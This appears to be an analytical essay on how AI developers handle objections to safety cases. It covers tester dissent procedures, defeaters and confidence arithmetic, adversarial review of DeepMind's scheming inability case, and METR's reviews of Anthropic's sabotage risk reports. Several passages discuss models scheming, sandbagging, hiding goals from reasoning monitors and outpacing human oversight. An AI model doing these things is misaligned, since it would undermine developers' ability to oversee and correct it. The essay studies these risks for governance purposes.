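A non-concurrence procedure would give testers the right to have an objection answered. The tester would file it before the release, a named person who did not write the safety case would have to reply in writing, and the executives would see both texts before deciding. They could still release the model. Anthropic's process for risk reports already does part of this, since executives receive colleagues' comments with the report. A non-concurrence procedure would add a duty to reply to each comment.

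Dissenters need both rights. They will hesitate to use even a very good procedure without protection from retaliation, and protection alone doesn't ensure that anyone responds to the objection. Formal channels also differ in timing. Reports under SB 53 can take up to three months to reach directors, by which time a company may have released another model or two.

Some managers will worry that giving dissenters a right to an answer would let them delay releases. The NRC's experience suggests that filings can be rare, but that each one can take a long time without a deadline. Unlike a regulator, an AI company also loses money while it waits. Requiring the company to reply within two or three weeks, and before release, would cap that cost.

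### Fear and the meaning of silence

Both NASA and the NRC forbid retaliation, but a rule can't easily prevent subtle penalties such as a lukewarm reference or a withheld invitation. The NRC's DPO procedure doesn't accept fully anonymous objections. At least one manager must know who the dissenter is, and that manager can act as a go-between. Even then, so few objections are filed that colleagues can often guess the name. NASA's older guidance warned staff that a dissent is "a big deal", which is honest but not encouraging. In July 2025 more than 280 current and former NASA employees signed a public letter of dissent against budget and policy changes, and Flying reported their complaint about a climate of fear that silences staff. That dispute was about policy, but engineers with technical concerns work in the same climate.

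Fear also makes silence misleading. Suppose that a system has a 10% chance of being unsafe. In an organisation where people speak freely, someone files a dissent 80% of the time if it is unsafe and 20% of the time if it is safe. If nobody files, the odds fall from 1 to 9 to

(1/9) × (0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.028,

a probability of about 2.7%. In a fearful organisation, the figures might be 20% and 5%. Silence then lowers the odds only to (1/9) × (0.8/0.95) ≈ 0.094, and the chance that the system is unsafe is still about 8.6%. A manager in the second organisation who writes "no dissents were filed" has reported almost nothing. Anonymous surveys that ask whether people would file could show which kind of organisation it is. The two dozen insiders who spoke to Axios about OpenAI and Anthropic chose a reporter, whatever channels their companies offered.

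### Judges, deadlines and the appendix

At the NRC and at NASA, the person who makes the final decision on a dissent also answers for the organisation's results. This is hard to avoid, because somebody has to be responsible for the decision, and a panel with no stake in the schedule could block everything without facing any consequences. The NRC's compromise is to have a panel of people outside the dispute write the analysis and let a manager decide. If the manager overrules the panel, the disagreement is on file. That seems better than having the same office write both the analysis and the decision, but it works only if somebody reads the file. At an AI company, where a handful of executives decide on every release, the analysis would have to come from people whose bonuses and promotions don't depend on the launch.

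Dissents are filed late partly because of the rules. DPOs and Formal Dissents both begin after a decision, when managers have announced it and other work depends on it. Changing the decision is then difficult, and the dissenter is asking people to admit a mistake. Before testing begins, a test plan could be revised in a day or two to address an objection. AI developers could open their channels at that stage, which would have let the tester who wanted four weeks say so while the schedule was still a draft.

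An agency can also record a dissent without letting it affect the decision. When NRC staff send the commissioners a document that is the subject of a differing professional opinion (DPO), they must attach the case file, but the official who signs the document can choose whether to mention the dispute in the text. Some do. In a paper on reactor inspections, for example, staff told the commissioners that they had considered a non-concurrence about how inspection findings are screened. If the text doesn't mention the dispute, a commissioner has to open the enclosures to learn that anyone disagreed.

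## Can objections be built into the argument itself?

Some safety engineers would put each objection into the safety case itself, as a defeater attached to the part it applies to, instead of leaving objections in a separate attachment. They hope that anyone who follows the argument will then also have to see the doubts about it.

### Attacking the claim, the evidence or the link between them

Suppose a developer claims that a small new model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks, meaning help well beyond what attackers already get from free software. The developer's evidence is the earlier test, in which the model worked alone and failed to break into 39 of 40 simulated company networks. Three colleagues object.

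| Objection | What it attacks | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The model did break into the fortieth network | The claim | Rebutting defeater |
| The testing software crashed in some runs, so some failures may not be real | The evidence | Undermining defeater |
| The tasks were too unlike real use, because a real attacker would work alongside the model | The link from the evidence to the claim | Undercutting defeater |

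According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), the philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters, and the engineer Charles Weinstock and colleagues later added undermining ones. Even if all 40 results are accurate, the undercutting defeater could be right and the model could greatly help a human attacker.

Asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false can reveal undercutting defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a program that judges whether other software has passed its tests. Engineers validated the program thoroughly on the previous version of the software, but the requirements have since changed slightly. The validation would have gone just as well whether or not the program can judge the changed requirements, so it is not evidence that the program can.

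A common measure of the weight of evidence *e* for a claim *c* is

(P(e if c is true) − P(e if c is false)) / (P(e if c is true) + P(e if c is false)),

which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that a harmless model would do as badly as this one did on the 40 networks 95% of the time. If the tests resembled real use, a dangerous model might do as badly only 10% of the time, and the measure would be 0.85/1.05, or about 0.81. If the tests were very unlike real use, a dangerous model might do as badly 90% of the time. The measure would then be 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03, and the same results would count for almost nothing.

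### How Assurance 2.0 records a doubt

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, another safety engineer, call their method for writing and checking safety cases Assurance 2.0. They want a case to be "indefeasible", meaning that its writers have dealt with doubts so thoroughly that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe a way to record doubts within an assurance case. Developers and reviewers can attach a doubt to any part of the case, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Someone must then investigate the doubt and record the investigation beneath it as a small argument. If the investigation refutes the doubt, the case stands, and the developers can keep the exchange as a commentary for later readers with the same worry. If it confirms the doubt,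 the developers must change the argument or the system, or explicitly accept the doubt as a residual risk.

Until one of these things has happened, the challenged claim counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. Other evidence for the claim can't outweigh the doubt. A confirmed defeater usually also leaves the claim unsupported rather than false, because a good reason to doubt something is rarely proof of the opposite. The exception is an "exact defeater", Bloomfield and colleagues' term for the direct negation of the claim.

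These rules keep the burden of proof on the author. The tester who thought two weeks was too short would not have to show that the model does better with four weeks. Once written down, the tester's doubt would leave the top claim unsupported until somebody answered it. The OpenAI testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off could have done the same. But one vague remark can delay an entire safety case, so an author under pressure has a strong reason to dispose of remarks quickly.

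### Three objections to one claim

When the three colleagues attach their defeaters, the claim that the model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks is no longer supported. The undermining defeater, which concerns the crashes, is the easiest to deal with. The team finds that the software crashed in five runs and repeats those runs. The model fails again each time, which refutes the defeater.

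The break-in is harder to answer. Fixing the weak password keeps the model out of the fortieth network but doesn't refute the objection, because plenty of real companies have weak passwords. So the team tries free password-guessing software on the original network, and it gets in just as fast. The team records this as a second defeater against the first, on the grounds that the break-in, though real, wasn't serious help by the developer's definition.

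To find out whether the tests were too unlike real use, the team has 20 junior security workers attack a copy of a real network, ten with the model and ten without it. Those with the model finish two of the five stages of the attack in half the time, which confirms the objection. The top claim is still unsupported, even though the team has answered the other two objections and the original 40 results haven't changed. The claim may still be true, since faster progress through two stages may not amount to serious help.

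In response to the undercutting defeater, the developer adds filters that block requests related to those two stages. When it repeats the trial, the advantage disappears. But the developer now has to claim that the model *with its filters* cannot give serious help, which requires new evidence that users can't get past the filters.

The example is about a small model because developers may soon be unable to argue this way about their most capable ones. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) expect inability arguments to stop being viable for those models, and cite the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

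### Accepting a doubt that remains

One doubt remains in the example because a trial with ten people in each group could easily miss a small advantage. A much larger trial would take months, so the developer might ask to accept this as a residual doubt.

Bloomfield and Rushby sort such doubts by risk, which is the likelihood of a failure multiplied by the harm it would do. A *significant* doubt is above the threshold for concern on its own, so the developer has to fix it rather than leave it as residual. A *minor* doubt is below the threshold, but many minor doubts could exceed it together, so someone must track the total. *Negligible* doubts stay below the threshold even when added up. The size of the trial may be more than a minor doubt if millions of people will use the model, because an advantage too small to detect with 20 people could still matter.

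Under the 2024 rules, accepting a doubt makes the defeater count as false, so the top claim can be true again. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is odd, since the case reaches confidence that there are no faults "by ignoring the remaining doubts and defeaters". They justify it on the grounds that somebody has consciously judged the risk insignificant and recorded that judgement.

This is reasonable if the person who judges the risk is competent and doesn't need the case to succeed. Otherwise, an author could use the label to dismiss an objection without answering it, which would suppress the objection even though it still appears in the text. Bloomfield and Rushby's safeguard is a "sentencing statement", in which the evaluators give their verdict and declare, among other things, that they have actively explored doubts and identified what evidence could disprove the case.

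Some risks are very difficult to estimate. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) considered a developer that relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of AI-enabled cyberattack. If doubt remains about whether the monitoring would detect an attack in time, somebody has to estimate how much harm a missed attack would do without knowing what the attack would be.

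### Gaining confidence only by removing doubts

In Assurance 2.0, the author builds a positive argument first and then uses defeaters to test it. In eliminative argumentation, which Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein developed, the author starts by listing the reasons the claim could be false, tries to eliminate them, and may accept the claim only when none are left. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting all the reasons it might be wrong. On this approach, another 40 failed break-ins would add no confidence unless they ruled out some particular way the model could be dangerous.

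Suppose the developer is 90% confident in its claim. Of the remaining 10%, it assigns 4% to unrealistic tests, 3% to badly written prompts and 3% to problems that nobody has thought of. If it rules out the first, its confidence should rise to 90/96, or about 94%. If it also rules out the second, its confidence should rise to 90/93, or about 97%. Ruling out known problems can't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about problems nobody has thought of.

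Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it to its earlier level. The answer probably depends on whether the argument's author had already allowed for the problem. The developer in the example had allowed for it, so its confidence rose. An author who had never thought of unrealistic tests would have been overconfident at 90%. Raising the objection should lower that figure, and refuting it would mostly restore the figure.

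### Why 95% overall takes 99.3% in each part

Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate how confident a decision-maker should be in a small piece of a safety case, the claim that a developer would detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI offline within seven days. The developer would need to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five and shut the system down within one. The claim about each step depends on evidence and on an assumption about that evidence, for example that a shutdown drill was realistic. The argument also assumes that the steps follow each other without delay, so it has seven parts that must all hold.

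If the parts are independent and each has probability *p*, the overall probability is their product. For 95% overall,

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927.

The other method adds up the doubts. The chance that at least one part fails can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances of failing, so it is enough if

7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.9929.

Either way, each part needs about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues' own illustrative figures for the seven parts ranged from 60% to 90%. Their product is

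0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

The doubts add up to 1.5, so the second method provides no guarantee. Refuting the more important of two defeaters would raise the product only to 0.25. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be extremely hard to reach for claims like these, and they studied only a small part of the full case.

Multiplying is correct only if the parts are independent, and here they probably aren't. The same team and budget may be behind the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown, so one round of cuts could damage all three. If all seven parts always held or failed together, 99.3% in each would mean 99.3% overall. If no two could fail at once, the doubts would simply add up and the overall figure would be 95%. The sum of doubts is therefore a safe minimum however the parts are related. (Barrett and colleagues list independence among its assumptions, but Bloomfield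 and Rushby's derivation doesn't need it.)

Dependence is more harmful when a developer offers two arguments for the same claim, either of which would be enough. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and they are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But if they rely on the same tests and would go wrong for the same reason, both will be wrong 10% of the time, so the second argument adds nothing.

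### A score that rewards leaving things out

With either method, adding a claim that is less than certain always lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby work through an argument four levels deep in which every part at the bottom is 99% certain, yet confidence in the top claim is 7%. A thorough case therefore tends to score worse than a sketchy one. If a company released models only when their safety cases scored 95%, authors could raise their scores by deleting weak claims, which are the ones executives most need to see.

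Bloomfield and Rushby let authors adjust the figures by hand to correct for this, but that gives a motivated author another way to reach the target. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute numbers and recommend the figures mainly for comparing parts of an argument. Practitioners are more sceptical. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 had a negative view of such calculations and only one had a positive view.

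The inputs are also questionable. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of a small OpenAI model estimate how likely various defeaters were to hold. The copies gave 66% to "Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" and 19% to models scheming. Ten repetitions produced similar estimates, but copies of one model have the same blind spots, so the estimates could be reproducible and still be wrong.

### "Acknowledged, unresolved"

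In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues published a safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They considered the danger that the agent might be scheming. They borrowed part of the case from Google DeepMind and listed 18 defeaters in a table, with the status and severity of each.

None of the 18 objections is marked as refuted. One is "superseded", because RobotCorp withdrew the claim it attacked, and most of the others are open in some form. Two have the status "Acknowledged, unresolved". The first, which Barrett and colleagues rate as high in severity, is that the AI may act faster than its overseers can respond. The second, rated moderate, is that one of the planned controls has no standard precedent, so past practice can't show how effective it needs to be.

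Barrett and colleagues write that open entries should not be treated as evidence that the case will fail, since they show where more evidence or argument is needed. This is right in that an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. But a case with an open, severe objection is still weaker than the same case with that objection refuted, and under the rules of Assurance 2.0 a single open entry leaves the top claim unsupported.

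The objections do seem to have influenced RobotCorp's decision, which changed from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in the safety case and its controls. Barrett and colleagues had not yet assessed the residual doubt, because they considered the case too immature. They also pointed out that nobody had compared the cost of the controls with the benefits of the agent, although the new decision depends on that comparison.

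RobotCorp is fictional and has no launch date, but a real company could release its product with objections still marked "Acknowledged, unresolved" in the table. An executive could learn from that label that somebody had read the objection, but not what anybody did about it. An open objection should change something about the project, though it need not stop it. For example, if RobotCorp can't show that its overseers are fast enough, it could let the agent suggest code but require a person to check it before it is added to the product. RobotCorp would then rely on that check instead of a quick response afterwards.

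Some objections can't be resolved by investigation. One entry in the table is that continued use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. Barrett and colleagues rate it as high and note that better evidence or arguments can't solve it. If "high" means above the threshold for concern, it can't be accepted as residual under Bloomfield and Rushby's categories, so RobotCorp could never deploy the agent as planned. RobotCorp could still limit what the agent can access, so that even an unforeseen change in behaviour would do little harm. If that isn't possible, somebody has to decide whether to go ahead despite the objection, and should record the reasons under their own name.

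### Easy objections and empty lists

Whoever writes the argument usually decides which defeaters, or objections, it lists. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors omit, misclassify or select objections to make a case look robust. They also fear that authors will concentrate on low-impact issues until the search for defeaters becomes a compliance exercise.

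A developer could list 30 objections, each with a 0.01% chance of being right, and refute them all, but this should raise the developer's confidence by only about 0.3 percentage points. The software that Bloomfield and Rushby helped to develop can report how many defeaters the developers examined, as a sign of their diligence, but developers could very easily inflate that number with such unlikely objections.

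Other lists are too vague to be useful. Gohar and colleagues found several published defeaters that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". A vague doubt is a fair way to start an investigation, but if it is still vague at the end, nobody can tell whether the author has answered it.

Even a good list of objections may not reach the people who decide. The version of the software that Bloomfield and Rushby described in 2022 hides refuted defeaters by default, although reviewers can reveal them. This keeps a large diagram readable, but an executive may see no objections in it and never learn that a colleague disputes one of the refutations.

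Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater. It records where the objection came from, the expertise of the people involved, the objection's severity, the reasons for including or dismissing it, any disagreement among reviewers and the remaining risk. An author who dismisses an objection on a card has to give a reason that others can check. But if the author never writes a card for an objection, others have no reason to check, and Gohar and colleagues accept that defeater hacking remains a risk.

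They suggest generating defeaters automatically from logs and failure histories. The break-in and the crashed runs would then go on the list whether or not the author thought they mattered. Doubts about method, such as whether two weeks of testing was enough, don't appear in logs, so they would need another source. *CoDefeater* (2024) and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) examine whether language models can supply objections. An author could still discard the inconvenient ones, so reviewers would need to see everything the model suggested. Barrett et al. would have the team search for objections first, then colleagues who didn't work on the case, and finally outsiders.

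No study seems to show that recording defeaters leads to better decisions about release. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two systems themselves and left user studies for later. Barrett and colleagues tested their 2026 method on a fictional company and on the argument of a book. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a report that engineers have applied eliminative argumentation successfully to real systems, but this doesn't show that the engineers would have made worse decisions without it. The closest experimental support is probably the finding that litigants became less biased after privately listing the weaknesses in their own case.

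## Does review by an opponent find what the authors missed?

The people who write a safety case usually also choose which objections to list, so they can choose easy ones, which an opponent has no reason to do. Researchers began testing decades ago whether an opponent improves a group's decisions. In 2026, six outsiders published the results of a three-month attempt to show that a Google DeepMind safety case failed.

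### Appointed critics and sincere ones

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for a group to choose a business strategy. In devil's advocacy, half the members wrote a recommendation and the assumptions behind it, and the other half attacked both without proposing anything of their own. In dialectical inquiry, the second half started from opposing assumptions and wrote a rival recommendation. In the third method, the members talked until they agreed.

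Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations and assumptions than simply talking did, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the groups that simply talked were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to work together again. This drawback of opposition could matter at an AI company, where the same people may prepare another release a few weeks later.

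Charles Schwenk pooled the research on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in 1990. He found that devil's advocacy worked better than giving decision-makers an expert's recommendation without criticism. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. An executive who receives only a safety case is in much the same position as the people who got only the expert's recommendation.

In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared someone who sincerely held a minority view with three versions of an appointed devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better ideas than any of them. In a related experiment, an appointed devil's advocate tended to make people think of further arguments for the view they already held. Perhaps people discount an objection when they know somebody was told to make it.

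A company looking for an opponent should therefore start with whoever already has doubts, such as the tester who thinks two weeks of testing was too short. If nobody has doubts, Schwenk's results suggest that an appointed critic is still better than none. However, unlike most reviewers of a safety case, the critics in these experiments could generally read whatever the rest of the group had read.

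### Two advocates and one decision-maker

Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed something similar for AI in 2024. One team would write the safety case, and a second would write a "risk case" arguing that the model is too dangerous. The decision-maker would then weigh the two cases.

The earlier example of ten tests shows why review by an opponent could work. An author who reports only the seven clean results makes the chance that the model is unsafe look like 0.6%, and an opponent who reports only the three concerns makes it look like 88%. A reader of both documents has all ten results and can work out the correct figure of 29%, even though both writers were one-sided. The reader needs to combine the evidence, because averaging the two conclusions would give 44%.

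Review by a second team works only if that team has the test logs. If it sees only the seven results that the first team chose to report, it can question how those tests were run, but it can't find the three that were left out.

In the dialectical method that Stephen Barrett and colleagues set out in 2025, the authors have to answer each defeater, or objection, that a challenger attaches. This makes an objection harder to ignore than it would be in a rival document that the authors never reply to. But the discussion follows the authors' own tree of claims, and in the invented example none of the four claims was about the model deleting the records of its break-in. A team writing a risk case could have started with that deletion.

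### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. They were concerned that the model might scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is running.
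2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm even if it is misaligned. DeepMind supported the first premise with published work and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests.

Barrett supervised the outside review described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Following a suggestion by Leveson, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because they thought this would counter the authors' confirmation bias. Each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts before the group met, so that nobody would adopt a colleague's view.

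The reviewers had trouble establishing what DeepMind was claiming. In the diagram of the argument, DeepMind states that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text is mostly about harm through scheming, and in the abstract DeepMind says only that the model is "almost certainly incapable". DeepMind also didn't define severe harm in the case. In another paper, it had written that society should decide where to draw that line. The reviewers replied that a developer still has to say what its own case covers. They set the threshold themselves at a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

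### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The first premise depends partly on a comparison with employees. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to do the same. In the diagram, this became the claim that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm".

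The reviewers looked for counterexamples and emphasised two. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases a change went out through a privileged route and the ordinary controls failed to stop it, without anyone needing to be skilled at concealment.

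Knight Capital is a weak example because its losses were less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. But losses from the CrowdStrike outage exceeded it, and one case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen.

DeepMind could still defend a more modest premise. Both failures were accidents, and a claim about stopping sabotage is narrower than a claim about stopping all severe harm. Companies also release vast numbers of software updates without a disaster, so ordinary oversight might make severe harm unlikely, though not impossible. DeepMind would then have to estimate how unlikely it is and show whether that estimate also applies to an AI model that works much faster than an employee.

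The reviewers' other criticism of this premise is harder to answer. DeepMind labelled the evidence for it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no worked examples, case studies or formal threat models in the paper. The closest thing was a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees. Anyone could have noticed this by looking for the evidence in the paper, but a reader who already agreed with the premise would have had little reason to look.

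### Eleven tests that may be worth three

DeepMind's tests were the evidence for the second premise. The reviewers used words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", to grade how strongly the results supported each claim, because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
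| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the aware behaviour that DeepMind's tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

The safety case depends on the broader claims, which are the ones with weak support. Their support is weak partly because the model was tested in a narrow setting, while in real use it might have other tools and a memory of earlier sessions. It is also weak because a model can fail a test of awareness by giving up early or handling the tools badly.

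The tests of situational awareness also overlapped. Nine of the eleven measured essentially the same ability, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If each independent failure doubled the odds that the model lacks situational awareness, eleven failures would multiply the odds by 2,048, but three would multiply them by only 8. Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers thought two meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it.

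These criticisms don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers accepted that the failures were real evidence of how the model behaved on those tasks, and they praised DeepMind for publishing the tests and stating its argument unusually clearly.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that a system is not safe enough, or that its safety case fails. In all three, the reviewers argued that the safety case fails.

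In the first, the reviewers argue that DeepMind's tests can't support such a strong conclusion. Its six parts include the overlap between tests and the possibility of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out. The reviewers add that testing a model's behaviour from outside can't provide enough assurance when the potential harm is so severe.

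The second concerns human oversight. The case includes no practical account of who would check the model's work or how. The comparison with employees is also weak, because copies of a model can all make the same mistake at once and produce more work than people can realistically review. Reviewers may also be tired, rushed or too ready to trust a computer.

The third counter-case is that testing the product is not enough. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also require evidence about the organisation and process that produced the product, and DeepMind's case had no such evidence.

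A counter-case of this kind is much easier to win than a safety case. Every part of a safety case may have to hold, whereas the reviewers treated any one of the first counter-case's six parts as sufficient if it was strong enough. If each had only a 20% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74.

A determined opponent will therefore nearly always find that a long argument fails to prove its conclusion. An executive told this still needs to know how much more dangerous the model might be as a result. The reviewers did not estimate that, partly because DeepMind had not told them enough about how it would use the model. A risk case of the kind Clymer and colleagues propose would have to try to estimate it.

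### Which objections were new?

The reviewers list 20 objections to particular parts of the argument and mark ten of them as "Already noted by GDM" (Google DeepMind). DeepMind had pointed out, for example, that AI might act faster than humans can oversee and that the tests might be too specific.

The ten new objections are mostly about what the claims covered and how well the evidence supported them. DeepMind's authors knew what they meant by "severe harm" and "deployment", so they were unlikely to notice that other readers wouldn't. The opponents also did not accept that the old objections were harmless. DeepMind had written that its case would hold in the near future despite them, but hadn't said how much risk they left or why that risk was acceptable.

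Nobody knows how many objections both sides missed. Reviewers who start by working alone could roughly estimate the number with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 objections, another finds 10, and six are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's objections, so we might guess that the second reviewer finds about half of all objections. That would make about 20 in total, of which the two found 16 and missed four. The true total is probably higher, because subtle objections are hard for both reviewers to see.

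Opposing reviewers can lose findings too. At the end of the project, the DeepMind reviewers went back to the doubts they had listed on first reading and found several significant ones they had never developed. One was that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when a model might be partly able to do it. They could recover these doubts only because they had kept the lists.

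### The reviews of Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR each reviewed the company's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Both accepted that the risk was low but criticised parts of the reasoning.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows what an outsider can find with access to private material. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One concerned whether training had put pressure on the model not to write suspicious thoughts in the reasoning it produces before it answers. Anthropic's staff could read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but finding none would be much less reassuring if there had been such pressure. Anthropic first replied that it had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might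 not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

Even a hostile reader of the published report could not have found this, because the evidence was in Anthropic's records. METR found it by asking a fairly friendly question. The DeepMind reviewers, who had very little contact with the developer, found gaps in the logic but could not check the underlying facts. An opponent may be best at examining an argument, but access matters more for finding false statements.

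An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, but the published version lists three significant and nine minor. Between the two versions, Anthropic fixed many of the problems and METR added some new issues to its list. The review therefore improved the report, although a reader who sees only the final versions will think the report's first draft was better than it was. METR gives the earlier numbers in a footnote.

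METR's main remaining disagreement with Anthropic was about whether the model could hide bad aims without reasoning about them in writing. Anthropic thought it couldn't conceal much this way on complex tasks. METR thought that not mentioning a goal might be simple enough for the model to learn to do "instinctively". This slightly reduced METR's confidence, but it still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because the model's abilities were limited and because of experience with earlier models.

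METR's checks on Anthropic's private statements were so limited that a developer that set out to mislead it might well have succeeded. METR planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to test whether those answers were accurate. By the time of writing it had interviewed only one, and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model.

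The two reviews also weren't fully independent. Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal team's review soon after METR started work. This probably saved time, but it makes the reviews' agreement less informative. The DeepMind reviewers recommend forming your own view of a case's weakest points before reading the developer's.

### Anthropic's rights over METR's text

A reviewer who finds a problem also has to be able to publish it. Anthropic's rights have differed from one METR review to another.

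| Published | Subject | Anthropic's right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report | Review before publication | No changes |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Review and edit METR's summary | METR approved the final text |
| October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August risk report | Veto publication | No redactions |
| November 2026 | Pace of AI research inside Anthropic | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |

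In 2025 METR and Anthropic had a confidentiality agreement and an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks but not judge METR's conclusions. The arrangement for Claude Mythos 5.1 was less independent. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could then edit it for the model's system card (METR, 2026). METR signed off on the result, but readers can't tell from the final text what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

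Giving a company a veto over a review is worse than giving it a right to redact, even if the company never uses the veto. A reviewer who knows that the company could block the whole review may soften a criticism without being asked. If the company does block the review, readers never learn about it, whereas a redacted review still lets the reviewer point out the gaps.

For the November assessment, METR spent much longer inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. The work took about six person-months, compared with four for the DeepMind review.

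In return for this access, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It made these disclosures at the top of its assessment, where it also said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. It included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

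Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the details could speed up other AI developers, is plausible for an assessment of how fast a company is improving its models, but much less plausible for an assessment of whether its safeguards work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where noted in the report, the companies' redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. The heavy redactions in November may therefore reflect the subject being assessed more than a general desire for secrecy.

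Disclosing the redactions solves part of the problem in the ten-test example, because a reader of the November assessment knows that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerns. But the reader still has to trust METR about which conclusion the missing evidence supports.

### What does independence require?

Anthropic wrote in its October announcement that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part of this standard. It took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, which METR mostly used for analysing data. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

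The critic SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

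METR published the criticism that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, and it later disagreed with the company about whether its models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. Neither fits the description of a captured reviewer. But friendship can make people generous, and these two cases don't rule out that METR was too gentle elsewhere, because there is no record of criticisms that somebody decided not to make.

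Gyges's point about authority seems stronger. METR's work inside Anthropic depends on offices, equipment and internal tools that the company provides, and *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions. A reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid surprising the company, even if the company doesn't pay for the review. This is arguably a form of the operational dependence that Anthropic's test rules out. A law or a long contract could fix the terms of access so that the company couldn't withdraw access after an unfavorable review.

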